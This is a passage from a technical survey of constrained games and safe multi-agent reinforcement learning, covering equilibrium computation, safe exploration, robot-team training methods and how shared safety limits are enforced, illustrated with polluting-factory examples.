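Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, state that strong duality holds under strict feasibility. The example by Alatur and colleagues seems to refute this. Whatever the other player does, each player can bring the cost to 0 by choosing Low, which is 1/2 below the threshold. Strict feasibility therefore holds, but the two values still differ, at 3.09 and 3.5.

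The learning algorithm by Feng, Dorothy and Fu resembles that of Chen and colleagues, but it finds a Nash equilibrium of the priced game in each round and can give later rounds more weight when it picks which round's policy to return. Feng, Dorothy and Fu bound both the expected gain from a safe deviation and the expected excess cost by a term of order ε + 1/√T, where ε is the error in solving the priced game. In the Low and High game, suppose the solver always returns the joint action with the highest priced potential. The price then stays close to 1 and the players switch between both playing Low and both playing High, so the algorithm returns an unsafe policy about half the time, even if it gives later rounds more weight.

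For each player, the paper's test for strict feasibility, which doesn't depend on duality, treats all the other players as one opponent who tries to make the shared cost as high as possible while the player tries to keep it low. Two-player zero-sum games of this kind are tractable. If the player can keep the cost below the threshold, the gap between the two is that player's margin.

#### Improving one player at a time

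Alatur and colleagues avoid the shared Lagrange multiplier by letting only one player change policy at a time. Their algorithm starts from a safe joint policy. In each round, every player computes a nearly best safe reply to the others' current policies, which is a single-agent problem. Only the player with the largest improvement switches to its new policy. The algorithm stops when no player's computed reply improves its reward by more than ε/2.

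Each switch raises the potential by more than ε/2, and the potential is bounded, so the switches must end. If the players don't know the rewards and transitions but can sample from a simulator, the algorithm needs about H⁸/(ε³ζ²) samples, where ζ is the margin in the strict feasibility condition. The algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. In the switching game with no mismatches allowed, for example, players who start with the old standard remain stuck with it.

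*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) removes the need for players to coordinate by taking turns. It shows that if the usual first-order conditions for a constrained maximum of the potential nearly hold, no player can gain much by a safe change to its own policy. Independent learners can therefore aim to satisfy these conditions without relying on strong duality. The next section covers learning in which every intermediate policy must also be safe.

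### Limits that must hold on every run

A limit on expected cost still allows expensive runs. In the lake example, factory 1's best policy has an expected damage of 2, but one run in three ends with a damage of 4. McMahan (2025), in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, studies a stricter condition. With probability 1, each player's accumulated cost must stay within its budget at every step:

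P[c_i,1 + … + c_i,h ≤ B_i for every step h] = 1.

If the damage may never exceed 2, factory 1 can run dirty in only one season and earns 1 extra instead of 4/3. The policy must also depend on past damage, because an action that is allowed at the start may push the total over the limit later.

A joint policy is an anytime-constrained equilibrium if it meets this condition and no player can gain by a deviation that keeps every player within budget. In McMahan's main definition, players commit before hearing recommendations, but the results also cover players who react to them. Such an equilibrium exists whenever any safe joint policy exists, and that policy need not stay under budget by any margin. An equilibrium in independent policies can exist only if some combination of independent policies is safe.

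Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, even with two players, one state and two joint actions. In one such game, a load of known size must fall on one of the two players at every step, and each player can bear exactly half the total. A safe policy exists only if the loads split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether a list of numbers has such a split is a standard NP-hard problem.

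#### Why the permitted actions depend on one another

In an ordinary game, each player has its own list of actions, and every combination is possible. A budget can destroy this structure. Suppose a season's cost to each factory is the number of dirty factories, and each factory has 1 unit of its budget left. One factory may run dirty, but not both:

| | Factory 2 clean | Factory 2 dirty |
|---|---|---|
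| **Factory 1 clean** | Permitted | Permitted |
| **Factory 1 dirty** | Permitted | Forbidden |

Separate lists of allowed actions can't express this constraint. If both factories' lists include Dirty, both may choose it at once. If one factory's list leaves it out, the lists rule out a safe combination. Standard methods for solving each step's game assume separate lists, so they do not apply.

#### How the algorithm copes

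McMahan's algorithm first finds every joint action that can be part of a safe policy. It builds a tree of possible positions, each a combination of step, state and accumulated costs. An action that stays within the limit now may lead to a position from which every continuation exceeds it, so the algorithm works back from the end. A position is safe if at least one joint action there is safe, and a joint action is safe if every position that might follow it is safe, since the limit must hold for every random outcome.

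The algorithm treats the accumulated costs as part of the state. This turns the limit on total costs over the whole game into a list of permitted joint actions at each position. Working backward from the last step, the algorithm solves a linear program at every position, using the value of later play to compute the payoffs. Only permitted joint actions may have positive probability. A deviation that could produce a forbidden joint action gets a payoff of minus infinity, so it never counts as profitable.

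Here, any mixture of two equilibria at a single position is also an equilibrium, which might not hold with expected costs. If a deviation might produce a forbidden combination under one of the equilibria, it might also do so under the mixture. A deviation that is safe at the mixture is therefore safe at both equilibria. It is unprofitable at both, and so at the mixture too.

The resulting equilibrium still applies after a player takes a safe action that the policy never recommends, because the policy specifies how everyone should continue.

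#### Running time and approximation

The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in the number of different combinations of accumulated costs, but that number can be exponential. With a fixed number of players, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of bits in each cost grows no faster than the logarithm of the game's size, but if the number of players can grow, the number of bits must be constant.

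When costs are specified more precisely, McMahan rounds each one down to a multiple of some unit. The algorithm then has fewer totals to track, but the true costs can exceed the budget slightly. A unit of εB/H keeps the excess within a fraction ε of the budget B over H steps. For example, if two players each have a budget of 100 for ten steps, costs are never negative, and the permitted excess is 5 percent, the unit is 0.5. Each player then has 201 possible totals, which makes about 40,000 pairs.

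With a fixed number of players, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the game's size and 1/ε, provided the largest possible cost in one step is at most a polynomial multiple of the budget. The approximation applies only to the budget in the agreed play. No player can gain by a deviation that keeps everyone strictly within the original budgets. Unless P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm that handles every game must relax the budgets somewhat, because even finding a policy that respects them exactly is NP-hard.

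## Learning safely when several players change strategy at once

Players who learn by repeated play may never settle on a constrained equilibrium, or they may break the limits before they reach one. Many learning methods guarantee only that the limits hold at the end or on average, which may be enough if the learning happens in a simulator. On a real lake, the players need safe exploration, where the limits hold throughout the learning.

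### When each player's limits depend only on itself

Bernasconi and colleagues give a learning algorithm for games in which a player's safe deviations don't depend on what the others do. Each player runs a regret minimiser, a procedure that picks one safe deviation per round and adjusts later picks based on the results. Regret is how much more the player would have earned by using the best single safe deviation in every round. A regret minimiser ensures that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

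Online gradient descent is one such procedure. After each round, it moves the current deviation a small step in the direction that would have raised the payoff. If the result is outside the safe set, the procedure replaces it with the nearest safe point.

In every round t, each player i does the following:

1. It gets a safe deviation φ_i,t from its regret minimiser.
2. It finds a mixed strategy x_i,t that this deviation leaves unchanged, and plays it. In symbols, x_i,t[a] = Σ_b φ_i,t[b, a] · x_i,t[b] for every action a.
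3. It observes what each safe deviation would have earned against the others' play in that round, and passes this to the regret minimiser.

After T rounds, the algorithm returns the average of the joint strategies z_1, …, z_T that the players used. A mediator can implement this average by picking one of the T rounds at random and drawing recommendations from that round's strategies. The players randomise independently in each round, but the average can be correlated because their strategies change over time.

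To illustrate the second step, suppose a factory's current deviation changes Clean to Dirty with probability 0.1 and Dirty to Clean with probability 0.3. If the factory runs dirty a quarter of the time, the deviation moves 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 of its play from Clean to Dirty and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 back. Running dirty a quarter of the time is therefore the strategy that this deviation leaves unchanged, called the deviation's stationary distribution.

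For the third step, the player has to know the average payoff of each of its actions, including those it didn't play, against the others' current strategies. It doesn't have to know the others' payoffs or costs.

#### Why the average is an equilibrium

Because the players use stationary distributions, φ_i,t ⋄ z_t = z_t. The deviation that the regret minimiser picked therefore earns exactly what the player actually earned. Low regret then means that, for every safe deviation φ_i,

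(1/T) · Σ_t [u_i(φ_i ⋄ z_t) − u_i(z_t)] ≤ ε_T,

where ε_T shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Payoffs are linear in the joint strategy, so the same inequality holds for the average strategy, and no player can gain more than ε_T by a safe deviation from it. To make ε_T ten times smaller, the players need a hundred times as many rounds. Each round takes polynomial time.

The same trick works for the costs. A player's expected cost in round t is the cost of φ_i,t ⋄ z_t, and φ_i,t is safe whatever the others do. Bernasconi and colleagues use this to prove that the average strategy is safe. But the argument applies to each round separately, so the players also stay within their expected-cost limits while they learn.

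Suppose each factory has its own quota, which lets it run dirty at most half the time, and consider only coarse deviations. A coarse deviation commits the player to one mixed strategy, which is also the deviation's stationary distribution. With gradient steps of 0.1, a factory that starts out clean runs dirty with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the first five rounds and 0.5 from then on, so it never exceeds its quota. Over T rounds, using 0.5 from the start would have earned it an average of 1.5/T more per round, or 0.015 when T is 100. This gap shrinks faster than 1/√T because running dirty is equally profitable in every round.

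#### Why shared limits break the argument

If a player's safe deviations depended on the others' play, the player would have to pick a deviation before knowing whether it was safe. Knowing the others' play in advance would not solve this, because a deviation can be unsafe in some rounds and still be safe against the average over all rounds.

This happens in the On and Off game if the players alternate between its two equilibria. Player 2 has no safe and profitable deviation in any single round, but always playing A is safe and profitable against the average over the rounds.

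The hardness result in the section on computation implies that an equally fast learning algorithm for all games with shared limits would also find Nash equilibria quickly. So any fast method for shared limits probably needs extra structure in the game.

### Two safe changes can be unsafe together

Under the lake cap p1 + p2 ≤ 1, suppose both factories run dirty a quarter of the time. Each can safely add 0.5 if the other doesn't change. If both add 0.5 at once, they reach (0.75, 0.75), and the total of 1.5 exceeds the cap.

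The definition of equilibrium tests one deviation at a time while everyone else's strategy stays fixed, but learners usually change their strategies together. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes a related mistake in multi-agent learning generally. Researchers often justify using single-agent algorithms by treating the other players as part of the environment. This justification is correct while the other players keep their strategies fixed, but fails when they are learning too.

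If the factories keep making their best safe replies, they never settle. At (0.75, 0.75), either factory acting alone would have to cut to 0.25 to bring the total down to 1. Both do so, which returns them to (0.25, 0.25) and restarts the cycle. The total alternates between 0.5 and 1.5, so it meets the cap on average but exceeds it every other round.

More players make the overshoot worse. If ten factories each run dirty 5 percent of the time, the total is 0.5 and each sees room for another 0.5. If they all use that room at once, the total is 5.5.

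There are several ways to prevent this. The table shows what each does from (0.25, 0.25):

| Rule | New probabilities | Total | Earnings | What the factories need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses all the room it sees | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | Nothing |
| Taking turns, factory 1 first | 0.75, 0.25 | 1 | 3, 1 | An agreed order |
| Dividing the room in advance | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 2, 2 | An agreed split |
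| Central filter that scales back unsafe plans | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 2, 2 | Someone who sees all plans before they take effect |

Taking turns, dividing the room and filtering all lead to a point on the line of equilibria, and each method determines which point is reached. When the factories take turns, the one that moves first takes all the remaining room and ends up earning three times as much as the other.

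Dividing the room in advance gives each factory 0.25 to add, and so a quota of 0.5. This turns the shared limit into two separate limits, so the algorithm of Bernasconi and colleagues applies. But if factory 2 never wanted to run dirty more than 30 percent of the time, 0.2 of the cap would go unused, even though factory 1 would use it. A fixed split also rules out safe combinations when the cost isn't a simple sum. If the limit is p1·p2 ≤ 1/4, quotas of one half each guarantee safety, but they exclude the safe pair (1, 1/4).

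A central filter, or shield, checks the joint plan and replaces it if it is unsafe. As the previous section showed, checking each player's plan separately is not enough. A filter also changes the players' incentives. Suppose that whenever the factories' probabilities of running dirty add up to more than 1, the filter shrinks both in proportion. If factory 1 asks for more, it gets a larger share of the cap and factory 2 gets a smaller one, and factory 1 benefits from both changes. Each factory therefore asks to run dirty all the time, whatever it expects the other to ask for, and the filter gives each a probability of one half. The filter replaces the line of equilibria with a single outcome, but the requests no longer show what the factories would do without it.

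### Taking turns with a guarantee

In each round of the coordinate-ascent algorithm of Alatur and colleagues, described in the previous section, only the player whose reply brings the largest improvement changes its policy. Because the other players' policies stay fixed, that player faces a constrained problem with a single decision maker, and if its new policy is safe for that problem, so is the joint policy.

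That covers the policies the players adopt, but they must also gather the information to compute them. With a simulator, a player can find out what happens after a dangerous action without anybody taking it. Without one, it has to learn from real play. Alatur and colleagues prove that, under additional assumptions, their algorithm can then explore safely and still reach a policy from which no player can gain more than ε. The number of samples is of order

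H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²),

ignoring logarithms, where H is again the number of steps. The number c depends on the constraint set and is at most ζ, the margin in the strict feasibility condition.

With a simulator, the bound was H⁸/(ε³ζ²). Exploring safely without a simulator multiplies the bound by at least H²/ε². For a game with ten steps and ε = 0.1, that is a factor of at least 10,000. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true difference may be smaller.

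The algorithm also has to start from a joint policy that is already safe. This is easy in the factory game, because both factories can start out clean. In a game with unknown costs, somebody has to know one safe policy before the learning begins. The guarantee covers only expected total costs, not the costs of every run.

Taking turns requires coordination, because the players have to compare their improvements and agree on who switches. The other players' replies then go unused. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* points out that a central node may be too expensive or may not exist, that players may want to keep their data private, and that competitors may refuse to coordinate.

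#### Learning without taking turns

The method in that paper lets all players update at once. Each player sees only the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the shared cost. In a potential game, this is enough for a player to estimate which direction to change its policy to raise the potential, because the change affects its own payoff by exactly as much as it affects the potential.

To keep the joint change under control, the method subtracts a penalty for moving far from the current joint policy and adds a similar penalty to the shared cost. For the factories, take the penalty to be the sum of the two squared changes. From (0.25, 0.25), they then look for the pair with the highest value of

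p1 + p2 − (p1 − 0.25)² − (p2 − 0.25)²

subject to

p1 + p2 + (p1 − 0.25)² + (p2 − 0.25)² ≤ 1.

The solution raises both probabilities by about 0.207, which brings the total to 0.914. The next round starts from there and brings it to 0.997. Since the penalty is never negative, each round's solution also meets the original cap, so the factories stay within it as they approach (0.5, 0.5).

But the players only approximate these solutions, using many smaller steps of a switching gradient method. This method improves the objective while the estimated cost is within the limit, and reduces the cost when it exceeds the limit. The smaller steps can therefore push the cost over the limit before the method corrects it, so the penalties alone don't guarantee safe exploration.

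The paper proves that the method finds an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium using a number of samples polynomial in the parameters of the game. The proof assumes a potential game, technical conditions on the constraint, and one cost that all players share. The paper leaves costs that differ between players for future work, so the method covers the lake cap but not the water example, in which each factory's cost was the other's pollution. The paper also tests the method in simulations of a pollution tax and of a market for locally produced energy.

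### When the players don't know the limit

A player who doesn't know their constraint has to learn it from experience without breaking it. For a single learner this is often possible. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives an algorithm that satisfies an unknown constraint in every round with high probability. It combines a procedure that estimates the constraint with one that picks good actions, then converts those picks into actions that are safe given what the learner knows so far. For linear constraints, the regret over T rounds compared with the best safe action grows only like √T. The paper also defines a measure of how hard a problem is to learn safely, and shows that some dependence on it is unavoidable.

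Suppose a single factory that runs dirty with probability p does damage k·p. The damage may not exceed 1, and the factory knows only that k is between 1 and 2. It can start at p = 0.5, which is safe even if k is 2. If its measurements then show that k is at most 1.25, it can raise p to 0.8. The factory is optimistic in trying to raise p, but it judges safety pessimistically by assuming the largest k its measurements allow.

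With two learners, this inference can go wrong. Suppose the damage is k·(p1 + p2), the true k is 1, and neither factory sees what the other does. Factory 1 raises p1 from 0.25 to 0.5 while factory 2 cuts p2 from 0.25 to 0. The damage stays at 0.5, so factory 1 may conclude that its extra pollution is harmless. The constraint hasn't changed, but the part of it that factory 1 observes depends on what factory 2 does.

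Several results for games therefore bound the total amount by which players break the limits, rather than guaranteeing safety in every round. *Online Game with Time-Varying Coupled Inequality Constraints* (2023) allows the shared limits to change over time. Regret can grow at close to √T, and the total violation grows at most like T^(3/4). Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study constrained Markov games between two players with opposed interests, each of whom affects only its own part of the state. Both regret and violation grow like √T.

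Ignoring constant factors, the difference between these rates after 10,000 rounds is:

| Growth of total violation | Total after 10,000 rounds | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| √T | 100 | 0.01 |
| T^(3/4) | 1,000 | 0.1 |

In both cases the average violation goes to zero, but the total keeps growing. That may be acceptable for network delays, but hardly for collisions. The result also depends on how a study counts violations. If unused room in one round can offset an excess in another, the two factories that alternate between totals of 0.5 and 1.5 have an accumulated violation of at most 0.5, however long they continue.

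*Multi-Agent Learning in Contextual Games under Unknown Constraints* (2023) simplifies the problem by assuming that each player's reward function stays the same over time. A player's reward for an action then varies only with the other players' actions and the context, which is information that can change from round to round, such as the weather. Earlier work had used this assumption to learn faster than a player could in an arbitrarily changing environment, but it did not include unknown constraints or a bound on violations. Ding and colleagues list safe exploration in other kinds of constrained Markov games as a direction for future work.

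### Training teams of robots

Experiments with neural networks mostly concern teams. The methods in this part are all fully cooperative, meaning the agents maximise one team reward. Their experiments measure how well the team performs and how often it stays safe. They don't test whether an agent with its own interests would gain by deviating safely, so they give little evidence of whether the trained behaviour is an equilibrium among selfish players.

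Gu and colleagues introduced multi-agent constrained policy optimisation, or MACPO, in 2021. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes MACPO as a method in which, in every round of training, the agents update their policies one after another, each taking account of the changes that earlier agents have just made. An agent looks for the update that most increases the estimated team reward while keeping the estimated cost within the budget and the new policy close to the old one. If no such update exists, it takes a step that lowers the cost.

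The procedure has theoretical bounds on both reward and cost, but in practice the agents work with samples and approximations, so the trained networks may still exceed the cost limit. Gu and colleagues also proposed a simpler method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight when the cost is too high. Later experiments often use both methods as baselines.

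#### Dividing a joint cost among agents

Suppose three robots push a large package towards a goal, and the package hits an obstacle. If all three get the same penalty, it doesn't distinguish the robot that could have steered the package away from the two that were rightly pushing forward. In an example by Zheng and colleagues, the robots then deadlock. Their method, SafeDiSTL, divides the penalty according to how much influence each robot had.

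The method first measures the worst violation in an episode, for example the deepest overlap between package and obstacle. It builds up this amount step by step, adding only the increase whenever the overlap exceeds the previous worst. If the overlap in four successive steps is 0, 2, 1 and 5 centimetres, the method adds 0, 2, 0 and 3, which sum to the worst overlap of 5.

SafeDiSTL then divides each penalty among the robots. It uses a differentiable simulator to compute how strongly each robot's action at that step affects the safety margin over the whole episode. If these sensitivities are 3, 1 and 0, the robots get 75, 25 and 0 percent of the penalty. SafeDiSTL multiplies these shares by the number of robots to keep the average penalty the same, so a penalty of 2 becomes 4.5, 1.5 and 0. The weight on the penalties still depends on the undivided total.

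The factories' quotas prevent violations by dividing the room under a cap in advance, whereas SafeDiSTL assigns responsibility after a violation so that the robots cause fewer in future. It doesn't make the training itself safe. Each robot's share of responsibility also measures only the size of its influence, so a robot that pushed the package away from the obstacle can get as large a penalty as one that pushed it closer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

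They trained each method six times on each task. In the transport task, every training run used 15 million simulated steps, followed by 500 test episodes. The table shows how often the package reached the goal without touching an obstacle, in percent:

| Obstacles | No constraint | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 0 | 7.0 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 16.2 |
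| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL does about five times as well as MAPPO-Lagrangian and four times as well as training without a constraint, but nearly two thirds of its episodes still fail. With three obstacles, its lead of 1.3 points is smaller than the 2.3-point standard deviation across its own training runs, and MAPPO-Lagrangian avoids contact slightly more often. The baselines also use a different penalty, which counts the overlap at every step, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from dividing the penalty.

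In a second task, four agents pass through two gaps between obstacles while staying close enough to communicate. With SafeDiSTL, they reached the goal without losing contact in 43.9 percent of episodes, compared with 4.4 percent for MACPO. With MAPPO-Lagrangian, the agents stayed in contact slightly more often than with SafeDiSTL (56.6 percent of episodes compared with 54.7) but reached the goal less often.

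The third task resembles the lake cap. Six outer regions of a city send traffic through a shared centre, which becomes congested if it holds more than about 8,786 vehicles. Each region controls how fast its own vehicles enter. All the constrained methods nearly eliminated overloading, but they differed in how many trips they allowed:

| Method | Completed trips, as a share of those without a constraint |
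|---|---|
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4% |
| MACPO | 47.6% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5% |

The regions earn a common reward for all completed trips. If each region were rewarded only for its own residents' trips, it would have the same reason as a factory to use any room the others left. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained division of the road space would last under those rewards.

#### A safety controller under a learned plan

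*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates coordination from safety. A neural network gives each robot a nearby target at regular intervals. A controller that doesn't learn moves the robot towards its target and adjusts any command that would lead to a collision. Because safety doesn't depend on how much the network has learned, the robots can explore from the start of training.

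The controller works with a slack variable μ, which measures the remaining room. If safety requires h(s) ≤ 0 in state s, the controller keeps

h(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0.

The states and slack values that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The controller cancels any drift that would carry the robot off the surface, corrects small errors, and keeps the part of the intended movement that runs along it. The maximum rate at which the slack can shrink falls to zero as the slack does, so the robot slows down as it approaches the constraint boundary.

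Each robot runs its own controller and treats its neighbours' movements as part of the drift. Guo and colleagues prove that if all robots start safe and use the controller, they stay safe for all time. The theorem assumes that no robot directly affects another's dynamics and that the controllers react continuously.

This approach avoids the problem of simultaneous changes by having players react continuously. Two factories that raised their pollution continuously and watched the total could both stop exactly at the cap, but with discrete steps they could overshoot. If each adds 0.02 per step from (0.25, 0.25), the total reaches 0.98 after twelve steps. Both then see room for another 0.02, and the total becomes 1.02. Real controllers also work in discrete steps, and Guo and colleagues give this as one cause of the violations that remained in their experiments, along with the fact that a robot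 considers only its nearest neighbours and doesn't see everything around it.

They tested the method in six simulated environments, four with ground robots in two dimensions and two with drones. They also tested a version in which robots head straight for their goals and one that adds only the safety controller. The table gives results for three of the environments. The first number in each cell is the percentage of robots that stayed safe throughout, and the second is the percentage that stayed safe and reached their goals:

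| Environment | Straight to the goal | With the safety controller | With learned targets too |
|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| LidarTarget | 62.4 / 59.9 | 98.8 / 71.0 | 99.7 / 71.9 |
| LinearDrone | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |

Most of the safety comes from the controller. Learning mainly helps the robots reach their goals without getting stuck, although it makes little difference in LidarTarget. Across all six environments, between 98.6 and 99.9 percent of robots stayed safe with the full method. The safety rate was also high throughout training, while the learned baselines, including MAPPO-Lagrangian, were often unsafe early on.

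These percentages are per robot rather than per run. The networks trained with three robots also worked with up to 21. With 21 robots, a safety rate of 99 percent per robot could mean that up to about one run in five includes an unsafe robot.

The controller is also fast because it uses a formula, whereas a standard alternative solves an optimisation problem at every step. Training took 8 to 10 hours instead of more than five days. But Guo and colleagues consider the controller less suitable for tasks with complex physical contact, such as moving objects, as the robots do in SafeDiSTL's transport task.

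The guarantee depends on every robot using the controller. When two robots approach each other, each keeps enough distance to stop if both brake. If they close at 4 metres per second and each can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, they need 2 metres to stop together. If only one brakes, they need 4 metres.

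## What stops a player from deviating unsafely

The safety guarantee for the robots in the previous section holds only if every robot uses the controller. Constrained equilibria similarly assume that every player obeys the safety constraint. The definition tests only safe deviations, so it leaves out the unsafe ones, which a regulator might fear most. At the middle of the line in the factory game, for example, only the cap keeps a factory from running dirty all the time. Calling that deviation unsafe doesn't make it less profitable, and the definition doesn't predict what a factory would do if it were willing to break the cap.

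Boufous and colleagues acknowledge that players may be able to choose forbidden strategies. They list agreements, self-restraint and outside enforcement as the usual reasons players don't, then take the constraints as given.

The objection applies to some constrained equilibria more than others. In the switching game with no mismatches allowed, the equilibrium where both players use the old standard needs enforcement, but the one where both use the new standard doesn't, because a player who left it would be worse off.

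### When the unsafe move is impossible

Some limits need no enforcement because nobody can break them. An advertiser with a prepaid account can't spend more than the account holds.

But this works only for limits on what actually happens. In the auctions discussed earlier, the budget limited a bidder's expected payment. A bidder with a budget of 10 may pay 20 half the time and nothing otherwise. Its account must then hold 20, so nothing physical stops it from paying 20 every time.

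A physical limit on joint play can also rule out an outcome while leaving players free to attempt it. Suppose running dirty requires a special fuel, and the supplier has enough for only one factory each day. Both factories can order the fuel, but only one can get it. If the supplier tosses a coin to choose, both order every day and each runs dirty half the time. The rationing rule determines the outcome, as the central filter did in the previous section.

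Models often impose physical limits and rules of conduct through the same constraints. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses one set of inequalities for collision avoidance, road boundaries and the vehicles' dynamic limits. A car can't brake harder than its brakes allow, but it can leave the road or hit another car. The equilibrium condition treats all of these actions as impossible.

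### When an authority prevents it

In the intersection example of Boufous and colleagues, the authority is traffic law. The rules described earlier forbade only two outcomes, both drivers going and both waiting. A strict version requires drivers to go on green and wait on red. This permits only one pair of strategies, so obeying the lights is the only constrained equilibrium.

In this example, obeying the lights would be an equilibrium even if no law required it. If the other driver obeys, going on red causes a crash, which is worse than waiting, and waiting on green gives up the gain from going.

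Enforcement matters if, for example, one driver has a heavy truck and would get 0.5 from going even when the other driver goes too. Obeying is still the only constrained equilibrium under the strict rules, but the truck driver would gain 0.5 by running a red light. If the police catch one offender in ten, the fine must be worth at least 5 to deter the truck driver. With such a fine, obeying is an ordinary equilibrium of a larger game that includes the police, and the constraint is shorthand for that game.

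The shorthand can obscure the authority's own incentives. In the inspection game from earlier, suppose a fine F replaces the rule that the factory must never be caught, and F exceeds the factory's gain of 1 from running dirty. In the only equilibrium, the factory runs dirty half the time and the inspector visits with probability 1/F. Raising the fine from 10 to 100 lowers the probability of a visit from 10 percent to 1 percent, but the factory runs dirty just as often. If the factory always ran clean, the inspector would have no reason to visit, and without visits the fine wouldn't deter the factory. The authority can keep the factory clean only if it commits to visiting with probability slightly above 1/F, even though it then expects to find nothing.

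Limits on averages are also hard to police. Suppose a factory may run dirty half the time but does so 60 percent of the time. A regulator who checks every day for 100 days would find about 60 dirty days instead of 50. But a factory that kept to the limit by randomising would still have about a 3 percent chance of 60 or more dirty days, so the regulator can't be sure the factory broke the limit.

### When the players have agreed to it

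Braouézec and Kiani prove that the pattern in the water example holds in general. If players who had to meet only their own limits agree to respect one another's as well, every existing equilibrium remains and new ones can appear. Feinstein and Rudloff (2021) independently prove a similar result in *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization*.

In one of Braouézec and Kiani's examples, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1 and want their own number to be low. Player 1 must keep the sum at or below 1, and player 2 must keep it at or above 1/2. Without an agreement, player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 has to choose 1/2. With an agreement, player 1 must also respect the minimum, and every pair that adds up to 1/2 is an equilibrium. The players can then split the 1/2 between them, but player 1 may still choose 0 and leave player 2 to choose 1/2.

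Their climate example has no equilibrium until the countries agree. Suppose, for example, that country 1 may burn at most 3 units of fossil fuel, while country 2 must keep their combined total at or below 2. Both profit from burning more. Country 1 therefore burns 3, which puts country 2 over its limit even if country 2 burns nothing. If country 1 agrees to respect country 2's limit, every division of 2 units between them is an equilibrium.

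A 2022 version of the paper claims that in games like this one, where players affect one another only through the constraints, the equilibria under the agreement are exactly the outcomes with the lowest total cost, or equivalently the highest total payoff. This looks wrong. If country 1 earns 2 per unit and country 2 earns 1, every division of the 2 units is still an equilibrium, but the total payoff is highest only when country 1 burns both units. The proof shows that any outcome with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium, but not the converse.

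The same version claims that these equilibria are all Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. That can fail too, if the permitted set has gaps. Suppose two firms must use the same standard, and each earns more with the new one whatever the other does. Both using the old standard is then an equilibrium, although both would earn more if they switched together.

Jordan and Kamgarpour justify their focus on shared constraints partly by showing that a game may have no equilibrium when each player has to satisfy only their own constraints. That is a good mathematical reason, but it isn't evidence that players will respect one another's constraints.

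Braouézec and Kiani discuss two ways to hold players to an agreement. With external coercion, an outside enforcer can fine players who break it. With internal coercion, as in many international treaties, no such enforcer exists and compliance is voluntary. They assume that the players have reached a binding agreement and don't model how they reached it.

Another of their examples, which they compare to tax competition in a fiscal union, shows how much this assumes. Each member wants to choose as low a number as possible, and may go as low as 0.5 if all the others choose at least 0.9. Under the agreement everyone chooses 0.9, but each would gain by going lower. If one member does, the others have no permitted choice.

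Repeated play can give players a reason to keep an agreement. Suppose the factories toss a coin every season to decide which one runs dirty, and if either breaks the agreement, both run dirty from then on. A factory whose turn it is to run clean earns 0 that season. It could earn 1 by running dirty, but it would then earn 1 in each later season instead of an average of 2. It therefore keeps the agreement if it values all future seasons together at least as much as the current one. A factory about to close does not value them that much, so it has a reason to break the agreement.

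But the same threat could also keep both factories clean in every season. A factory that broke that agreement would again gain 1 at first, but then lose 2 per season instead of 1. So repetition can explain why players comply, but not why they would choose the coin toss, which uses the whole cap.

In *Equilibrium and Infeasibility*, Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026) propose a way to predict play in games where some players' choices can leave others with no permitted choice. Each player incurs a penalty for exceeding its own limit, and a solution is a point that the equilibria approach as the penalty grows without bound. They prove that a solution exists under conditions much like Rosen's, even if no joint play satisfies everyone's limits.

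In the climate example without an agreement, if the penalty is proportional to the square of the excess, country 1 burns 3 units and country 2 burns nothing. Country 2 is still 1 unit over its limit. This describes players who come as close to their own limits as they can, rather than players who could meet their limits but choose not to.

### When players restrain themselves

A player may respect a limit because it cares more about safety than about its payoff. If all players have this priority, a constrained equilibrium describes their behavior well.

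If only some players respect the safety limit, the others can exploit them. Suppose factory 1 respects the lake cap of 1 but factory 2 ignores it and always runs dirty. Factory 1 must then always run clean to keep the total within the cap, so it earns nothing while factory 2 earns 4. If factory 1 ignored the cap too, it would earn 1. The outcome when only factory 2 ignores the cap is one end of the line of equilibria, so someone who saw only how often each factory ran dirty couldn't tell that one of them was ignoring the cap. With a cap of 0.5, factory 1 would have no safe choice.

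Self-restraint also raises the question of who should give way. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2024) assumes "for simplicity" that all players are equally responsible for satisfying shared constraints. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) considers a human and a robot that must together stay within distance limits and avoid obstacles. A designer can program the robot to respect these constraints, for example with a shield, but can only assume that the human will. A robot that always gives way is in the same position as factory 1.

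### Whether a player can know that its deviation is safe

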